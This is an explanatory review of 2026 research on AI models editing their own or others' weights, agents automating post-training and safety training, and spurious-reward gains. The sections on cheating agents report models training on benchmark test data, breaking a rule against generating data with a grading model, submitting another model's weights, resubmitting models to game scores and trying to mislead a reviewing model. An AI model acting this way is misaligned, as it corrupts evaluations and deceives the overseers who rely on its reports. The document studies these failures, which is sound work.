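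Researchers can use behavioural tests to look for such additions. Zhong and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions unrelated to the document and found that CLIK's adapters preserved 96.4% of the original model's accuracy, compared with 97.8% when the document was in the prompt. They also asked questions about one passage while the model had an adapter made from another, and 5.4% of the answers used material from the wrong passage. These tests cover only factual answers, so an adapter could pass them and still change the model's behaviour in untested situations.

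## Can a model rewrite its own weights without training?

Direct weight editing, in which a model changes weights with code and no gradient steps, drew wide attention on 2 November 2026, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

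Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model with 27 billion weights had improved itself by up to 6.6 points. In both studies, most of the gain came from helping a model finish its answers.

### One model edits another

Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons at length before it answers, and it often repeats the same passage until it reaches the 32,768-token limit. It hit the limit in 85 of its first 96 answers, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

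*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarizes how Astra found a fix. Astra had practice problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks. It could read and change the weights in a Python session and run the small model up to 50 times. These studies call each run a forward pass, although one run covers a whole batch of problems.

Each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A direction in the hidden state is a fixed pattern across those numbers, which can be strong, weak or absent. Astra traced the loops to one direction that layers 15 and 19 were adding, and it subtracted that direction from 64 columns of a weight matrix in each of the two layers. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in total. Inc. Russia reports that the session lasted about 20.3 hours.

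After the edit, the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The share that finished rose by about 60 points and accuracy rose by 40, so finishing more answers is enough to explain the gain in accuracy. The model also improved on GSM8K, from 13.8% to 67.1%, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%. Astra had practised only on mathematics, so the IFEval result suggests that the loops were a general fault.

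Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. According to IT之家, they concluded that the method can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but can't necessarily create new ones.

### Many ways to stop a loop

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and wrote the grading rules before the first run. With budgets of 10, 25 and 50 forward passes, Claude raised the small model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1%. Claude did not help Gemma either. The main result was the same with a different editor, but Claude's edits had little in common with Astra's.

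All of Claude's edits acted at the model's output. They changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, and they scaled the final normalization, a step just before the model scores the possible next tokens. That last change works like a change of sampling temperature. A model chooses each token with a probability proportional to

e^(z/T)

where z is the token's score and T the temperature. Multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect as replacing T with T/c. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2 and T is 1, so their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If c is 0.5, they become 73% and 27%. A model that is about to repeat itself is then more likely to pick a word that breaks the loop.

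When Kundu applied only the scaling, the MATH-500 score rose to between 20.9% and 22.1%, and the IFEval score improved by nearly as much as with the full edit. A user can reproduce the scaling by adjusting the temperature, without changing the weights.

In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), tiny edits found by gradient descent also stopped a small model's loops, and they gave further benefit when combined with a frontier model's edit. In *Keel* (2026), a frontier model removed similar loops from a small model that reads images. If so many different changes stop the loops, stopping them is weak evidence that an editor has found their cause.

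Other studies suggest that direct editing can do more than remove loops. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a frozen language model write programs that compute a weight change from a network's existing weights and a description of the task. They report that these changes gave networks new capabilities in language, navigation and image recognition. Rerunning a program on a separately trained network also worked, but copying the original weight changes to it did not, so the programs evidently adapt to the network they edit.

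*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares such edits with training. Frontier models edited the weights of weaker models to teach them a task from sixteen examples. In most runs, the edits caused roughly the same internal change as putting those examples in a prompt would have. For a model with 7 billion weights, six completed programs averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA fine-tuning. But that comparison leaves out unfinished runs, and the frontier models drew on their own knowledge of the task. The paper concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy", because one can read the change in the weights.

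Models do less well on a broader set of tasks. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested frontier models on 42 tasks and found that they could write small control programs as network weights but could not yet patch language models. The models also could not tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

### A session on one's own weights

Fan and colleagues made the editor and the edited network the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. Before each session, their software ran the model on 256 practice problems. It then gave the model its graded answers and told it how many had run out of tokens or ended in repetition. On each turn, the model writes a short rationale and takes one of three actions:

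- It runs Python code that can read or replace its weights, up to 200 times in a session.
- It answers practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both.
- It reads the hidden states that its weights produce on texts it chooses.

The last two actions can use at most 20 forward passes in total. The edits affect only these test runs, and the model that reasons and writes the code keeps its original weights throughout the session.

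The software rejects code that computes gradients, runs an optimizer, loads another model or accesses the network. It also blocks edits to the input embedding, the final normalization and the output layer, and any edit that only multiplies a whole tensor (a named block of weights) by a constant. Fan and colleagues excluded such rescaling because it would act like changing the temperature. Their rules would have blocked the scaling that Claude used in Kundu's experiment.

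To test an edit, the model runs a paired test, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let g be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with an unfinished answer counting as wrong. For problem i, with n answers from each set of weights, the change is

dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ after the edit − gᵢⱼ before it)

The estimated gain δ is the average of dᵢ over all m problems, and its standard error is

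SE = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose the model answers each of four problems twice before the edit and twice after, and the edit corrects one answer on each of two problems. The changes in accuracy are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The average gain is 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 14 points, so four problems provide little evidence that the edit helped.

Pairing removes the effect of differences in problem difficulty, but some randomness remains because the software can't reproduce answers exactly, even with the same seed. Two runs of the original model would also differ on some problems.

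### Weakening one direction

The Python session includes a ready-made function for weakening a direction in what a matrix writes:

W ← W − α u uᵀW

If a weight matrix W outputs y for some input, the edited matrix outputs y − α(u · y)u, where u is a vector of length 1 and α is the share of y's component along u that the edit removes.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (2, 11), the amount of y along u would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10. With α = 0.05, the edit subtracts 0.05 × 10 × u = (0.3, 0.4) from y, which leaves (1.7, 10.6). The amount along u falls 5% to 9.5, and the part of y at right angles to u doesn't change. With α = 1, the amount along u would be zero. A value above 1 reverses its sign, so α = 5 would turn 10 into −40.

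In its first complete session, the model could use 16,384 tokens per answer. The tests were slow, and the model withdrew its edit after a broader test showed almost no benefit. Fan and colleagues cut the limit to 4,096 tokens for the next session so that the model could run more tests. At that limit, 80.5% of its practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were right.

The model first edited layers 56 and 48, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but this mostly made it worse. It then averaged the layer 8 hidden states of 20 finished answers, did the same for 20 unfinished ones, and took the difference between the two averages as u. It removed 5% of u from two matrices. This edit did better on all three of the model's tests, so the model submitted it.

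Fan and colleagues evaluated the edit on 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, at the full 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. To test whether this was chance, they randomly flipped the sign of each problem's change 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as high as the observed one, which gave p = 0.038. They had chosen this test in advance, but it is one-sided, and a test for a change in either direction would give roughly 0.08. The effect is small enough that it needs to be replicated before it can be given much weight.

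### Eight more sessions

In a second protocol, the software also reserved 300 practice problems that the model couldn't see and tested each finished edit on 256 of them. After seeing the result, the model chose whether to submit the edit. It could also test up to four edits side by side.

In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. On the 490 held-out problems, session 1's edit added 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Session 2's edit added 4.0 and session 8's added 6.6, both with p below 0.00001. The check predicted the size of the gain poorly, since it had shown 2.5 points for both session 1 and session 8.

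The table shows how the two successful edits worked. Its last column divides the share of correct answers by the share that finished.

| Weights | Finished within the limit | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Session 2's edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8's edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The edited models finished more answers and were right just as often when they finished. The additional answers may have been on harder problems, which could hide a small improvement in reasoning, but the figures don't show one. The edits are still useful because the model solves more problems with the same number of tokens. A longer token limit or a different sampling temperature might recover some of the same answers, but Fan and colleagues don't compare their edits with either.

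Session 8's edit was also very simple. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, a form of attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and gradually discards older material. The edit added 0.5 to a bias in all 48 layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes the layers discard older material faster and keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. The rules forbid multiplying a whole tensor by a constant but allow adding a constant to it. An engineer who knew which bias to change could have found this edit by trying a few values, but the paper does not include such a search for comparison.

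Session 2 applied the direction formula to the last layer with α = 5, which reversed a direction that separates finished from unfinished answers. This layer comes just before the parts of the network that the rules protect.

### Gains that don't build on each other

Fan and colleagues write that over eight consecutive sessions the model's accuracy "only rises". Their figure shows the accuracy of the model in use rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3%, then 63.8%. However, every session starts from the original weights, and each new edit replaces the previous one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, makes the same point.

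The steady rise in accuracy depends on the order of the sessions, because the software compares each edit with the original model, not the model in use. If session 8 had come first and session 1 later, the rules would have let the model replace a version scoring 63.8% with one scoring 57.8%. Accuracy would have risen at every step in only one of the six possible orders of the three submitted edits.

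The appendix also lists sessions outside the main results. Two sessions under a previous version of the second protocol produced no submissions. Fan and colleagues stopped three others early, one each with the 4B, 9B and 27B models. Across all sessions, the 27B model had thirteen attempts on its own undamaged weights and submitted four edits, three of them significantly better than the original. The 6.6-point gain was the best result from these attempts. The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November.

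### Repairing a damaged copy

When a model tries to edit its own weights and fails, the result is hard to interpret because there may be no simple fault to fix. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault by overwriting eight rows of a matrix in layer 30 of a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model acted as editor, and they told it only that some of the copy's values were corrupted.

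The model first edited the early layers, but those edits failed. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight size in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. The model capped extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others at 15 times the median. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original.

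Most of the shortfall came from unnecessary changes. When Fan and colleagues applied only the layer 30 repair, the copy solved 55.0%. The full repair also raised the copy's average on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested the repair only on text. The original averaged 84.3% on those benchmarks.

This is better evidence of diagnosis than the 6.6-point gain, since the researchers knew the cause and the model named the right matrix. But the fault was easy to find. Weaker noise in the same rows had barely affected accuracy, so the researchers used noise with 200 times the matrix's normal spread. A simple search for outliers exposes damage of that size. The repair also only moves a broken copy back towards the original model's performance, without exceeding it.

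### Does the ability emerge with scale?

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family. The 2B model made no edit, and nine in ten of its code runs failed. At one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model added random noise and tried other guesses. Its edited version solved no problems in any of its 17 paired tests, yet the model kept adding edits. It withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not detect a drop in accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

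None of the three models could repair a damaged copy of itself either. The 9B model's code printed a statistic in which the damaged matrix differed from the others by a factor of about eight, but the model did not act on it.

From this, Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting "emerges with scale". The evidence comes from one model family, with one complete session per smaller model on each task. The sessions on undamaged weights also weren't fully comparable. At 16,384 tokens, the only limit all four sizes shared, the 27B model withdrew its edit too. It succeeded only in later sessions with the shorter limit, which was never tested on the smaller models. The damaged-copy task is a fairer comparison, and only the 27B model succeeded at it.

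A still smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, improved itself when Ling and colleagues had it edit its own weights. Software handled much of the work that Fan and colleagues' small models had failed at. The model chooses tensors from a list, sees some of their values and statistics, and fills in a form specifying one of seven operations, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. The software guarantees that the form is valid, tests every edit on two batches of practice problems, and keeps only the edits that help.

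Starting from the original weights, the best of many runs raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0% and MATH-500 accuracy from 7.0% to 24.7%. The runs that Ling and colleagues picked before the search gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500 under the better of two set-ups. A useful edit therefore doesn't require a 27B model. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the larger model mainly added the ability to run the experiment, including writing working code, designing tests and dropping edits that failed.

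In this system, each edit the software keeps becomes part of the model that proposes the next one, so edits build on each other. Continuing from selected models raised the best MATH-500 score to 32.2%, though typical runs made little further progress. Ling and colleagues also tried an editor that kept its original weights while only the problem-solving copy changed. This editor did about as well on average, so there was no clear sign that the edits made the model better at editing, which recursive self-improvement would require.

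### Search or understanding?

The 0.8B model's explanations rarely matched its edits. One explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." In its best edit from the original weights, the model multiplied one tensor by −1.979, which it had just read was the average of another tensor. Its explanation described this as undoing an earlier multiplication by the same number, which would have required division. The practice scores jumped anyway, and the software kept the edit.

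Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. Under the first set-up and with the same number of attempts, random search reached 32.8% on GSM8K, compared with 31.9% for self-editing. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3%. The model's choices seem to help on MATH-500, the harder test, but much of the gain on GSM8K comes from trying many edits and keeping those that happen to work.

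The same researchers re-evaluated two edits that Takehi and colleagues had published. Astra's simpler edit, which sets 256 columns of one matrix to zero, scored 13.8% on MATH-500, about the same as the best single random edit at 14.0%. Its stronger edit scored 49.5%. Astra computed that edit from the small model's internal activity, and the random program could not have produced it. A frontier model can evidently do better than random editing, at least on a fault this prominent.

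It is less clear how well such models read weights. In Kundu's replication, Claude had to name the training language of three small text models from their middle layers. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although one model had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes another model's readings as local arithmetic combined with prior expectations, and warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search.

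Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher not involved in the MIT work, suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra probably gained its abilities by training on accounts of people's earlier experiments. Researchers were removing directions from language models' weights before these studies. Fan and colleagues gave their model a function for doing so, but the model's best edit didn't use it.

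## Can AI agents run a model's fine-tuning, and do deployed systems do so?

An agent can improve a model without reading individual weights, because it can use the same training tools as an engineer. It finds or writes training data, writes and runs a training script, tests the result, and submits the new weights. In the main experiments, a large commercial model is the agent and trains a much smaller model.

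Most of this work concerns post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

### Ten hours on one processor

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They paired each of four base models, which had 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 tasks. The agents got no starter code, training data or settings. They were not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code, or submit a model trained from anything other than the given base.

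In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3 4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training a LoRA adapter on 203,178 examples. Training would have taken nearly 15 hours, but the command timed out after almost six. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's own computation cost $4.62.

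The agents were free to use any training method, but all relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, in a minority of tasks and nearly always as a second stage after fine-tuning. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings, often through several versions of the same script.

The table shows the three best agents, with scores in percent averaged over the four base models. BFCL tests whether a model can write a correct call to a software function.

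| Model tested | Overall | BFCL | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tuned versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 29.2 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 5.0 |
| Trained by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 62.8 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Trained by GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 30.2 | 23.7 | 0.8 |
| Base model, examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
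| Base model, no examples | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

The overall score also includes creative writing and health advice, and it gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' tuning gained least.

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but putting a few worked examples in the prompt more than doubled it without any training. The remaining 5.1-point difference comes entirely from BFCL, the function-calling test, which contributes about 5.5 points to Opus 4.6's lead under the benchmark's weights. On the other six tests combined, its models did slightly worse than the prompted base models. Rank and colleagues expect the first gains to be easy, because base models can often answer correctly but use the wrong format.

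An agent can beat a model's developers on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's tuned version. Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had to improve only one score. There is also some reason to doubt the 89%, because the same agent trained on BFCL's test data with three of the four base models. The dataset's "train" section contains the test questions, and the agent often failed to notice. A run flagged for contamination gets the base model's score, so the 89% run must have passed the checks, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can miss contamination.

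Scores have risen since March 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports results separately for three base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of them, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the developer's version scored 44.8%. The agent closed 79% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 in March, though the March figure is an average over four base models. The agent's version scored higher than the developer's on BFCL (93.5% to 84.0%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%).

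Other researchers have tried to make agents better at post-training. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, argue that the agent has to plan experiments and keep track of them over many hours, as well as write code. Their system gives the agent separate workflows for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates post-training tasks for a model to practise on, so that the skill can be trained into the model's weights. A model trained this way could in principle post-train its successor.

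### Agents that cheat

Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the agents' code and data for cheating. It flagged 23 cases of contamination among the agents added in a later round of testing. The simplest method was to train directly on the benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into data it labelled as synthetic, in one case changing only the function names. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted the developer's tuned model.

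Rank and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max access to an OpenAI model for grading only. After about two and a half hours, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was not allowed to use that model to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

They also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the benchmark with no flags, so these results are weak evidence of a general pattern.

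The line between cheating and normal development is also unclear. Agents are allowed to run the evaluation during the session, and in the Gemma example the interim tests used 150 of HumanEval's own problems. Agents can choose between versions by these scores without breaking the rules, but the problems are then no longer strictly held out. Opus 4.6 went further: it looked up which BFCL problems its model had failed and wrote training data to fix those failures, which Rank and colleagues count as contamination.

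### Training away unwanted behaviour

Agents can also run safety training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with little human intervention, fine-tunes models to reduce problems such as political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a much larger experiment, carried out through Anthropic's Fellows Program.

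They chose ten failures:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy);
- complying with a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak);
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output (prompt injection);
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source does not support (hallucination);
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a flawed measure of a goal instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking);
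- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. A second copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the results and build on each other's code.

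The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, it measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training covered:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes 0.5 of the distance to 1.0. The researchers then take the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven improvement. If a model closes 0.5 of the distance on one benchmark and 0.02 on another, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1, while the ordinary average would be 0.26.

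Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. About three quarters used text that the small model had generated itself, though the agent decided how to produce and select it. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. The jailbreak methods combined fine-tuning with direct weight edits to an internal direction linked to refusal. The agents usually followed the dominant method in the literature, but on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty they switched from fine-tuning to preference optimization when it scored better.

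For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and in almost every case the method also helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure.

Anthropic's summary also says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the detailed results suggest some loss. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell with the fixes for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking fix also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. The fixes passed the capability check because it reliably detects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the IFEval drops could be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to explain all ten.

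### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and for all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

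Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and try again, while each person submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. Comparing the human ideas with each agent's first proposal, or letting people revise theirs, would be fairer. The experiment does show that agents can search many methods at low cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid the researchers $150.

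In a separate test, the researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But people still chose the failures and the benchmarks.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and none of these became a reported result. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals.

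One further experiment comes closer to a model shaping its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had optimized for that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how close the two models are in general. Sonnet could write only data, and people set the goal, the training method and the rules for rejecting a result.

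### What developers have put into use

Such work already extends beyond experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models "are now contributing to the development of their successors". A model contributes when it writes some of the code or data used to build its successor. Laboratories also publish their own figures for how much of their research AI leads, but each laboratory decides what counts as leading. A model that leads a project under human supervision isn't choosing its own weight updates. The project may not involve the model's weights, and people can reject the result.

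Transformer reported in early 2026 that developers freeze the weights of frontier models once they deploy them. A product can still remember its users without weight updates, because stored notes like Claude's are enough. Meta's Muse Wonder has a feature called Active Memory, which keeps a user's context across conversations, according to SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*.

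In some products, the weights change after release. Google lets customers train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, as Transformer notes. Datawizz (2026) sells a system that turns a company's user feedback and failed requests into training data for its specialized models. The customer's staff can then train an update, and the system tests it against real traffic before release. Cognitum One (2026) claims that its MetaLLM product can patch models on a company's own hardware "directly in their weights", but it does not say that the model chooses the patch.

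News searches on 4 December 2026 found no developer announcing a released model that decides its own weight updates. The searches did not cover developers' product pages, so they could have missed a feature that got no press coverage. The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues, whose model edited its own weights in the laboratory, want a person to approve every model made this way.

Developers have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. Transformer points out that if a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. IBM architect Gabe Goodhart says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that static weights help build trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might also behave differently for different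 users.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that laboratories are wasting their most valuable data, because users' needs and a model's typical mistakes become clear only after release. It estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computation to run models for users, and that almost none of the resulting experience gets back into the weights.

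## Can reported gains come from what the model already knew?

A model's test score can rise sharply after training that contains no information about the right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of mathematics problems, varying only the reward rule. A spurious reward is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

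| The model's answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it is right | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a LaTeX answer box, whatever is inside | 13.8 |

Other model families mostly did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from true answers, and Llama models usually stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. The effect also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, rewards that didn't use true answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

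### Habits that training amplifies

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its MATH-500 answers, the untrained model writes Python code and predicts what it would print, without being able to run it. Those answers are right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the model wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

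The researchers produced part of the gain without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Writing code also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and most of its gain came from problems where it switched from code to ordinary language. Habits other than writing code also contributed. When the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python, the answer-box reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500.

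It is less obvious how a coin flip can strengthen any habit. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for its group, so the effects of random rewards should cancel out. The proposed explanation lies in a safeguard called clipping. It compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer:

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

Once ρ leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, updates that would push it further out no longer count, but updates that would bring it back still do.

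*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why clipping favours likely tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.5 has an allowed range of 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping can push it back from either side. A token that starts at 0.85 has a range of 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never pushes it down, but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. Over many random updates, the model therefore tends to produce already likely tokens even more often.

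When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they name clipping as the mechanism and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees about the mechanism. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, the 2025 paper argues that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that gains also occur outside the Qwen family.

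### Learning the format

Some of the gain may come from adapting to the test's format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapper around a question, makes the base models much worse at MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brings Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao and colleagues, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random-reward training did, without any change to the weights. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a gain credited to better reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few worked examples.

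The format of the answer matters too, because a program usually has to find the answer in the model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model puts B in a LaTeX box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes counts the first as wrong. On 500 science questions, such a program reported a gain of 30.6 points. A program that reads both formats found a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs, so the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, came from format.

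Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, each a base model and its trained version, answer format accounted for 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. Lyu chose which programs to pair with which tests, so these aren't the developers' published gains. For a pair with 32 billion weights and a different training recipe, the share was almost zero. On MATH-500, both the base and trained models already boxed nearly all their answers, so this kind of format learning can't explain much of the gain there.

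### Remembered questions

The Qwen models' earlier training data may also have included test problems or their answers, which is called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* checks for this by giving a model only the first part of each question. In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and then correctly answered 7.

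The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that many of the older MATH-500 questions were in its training data. It doesn't prove that memorization caused the random-reward gains, since a model can have memorized a question and still work out the answer.

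To test the cause, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. A program combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. Answers often have long decimals, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The correct reward therefore gives partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b,

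r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

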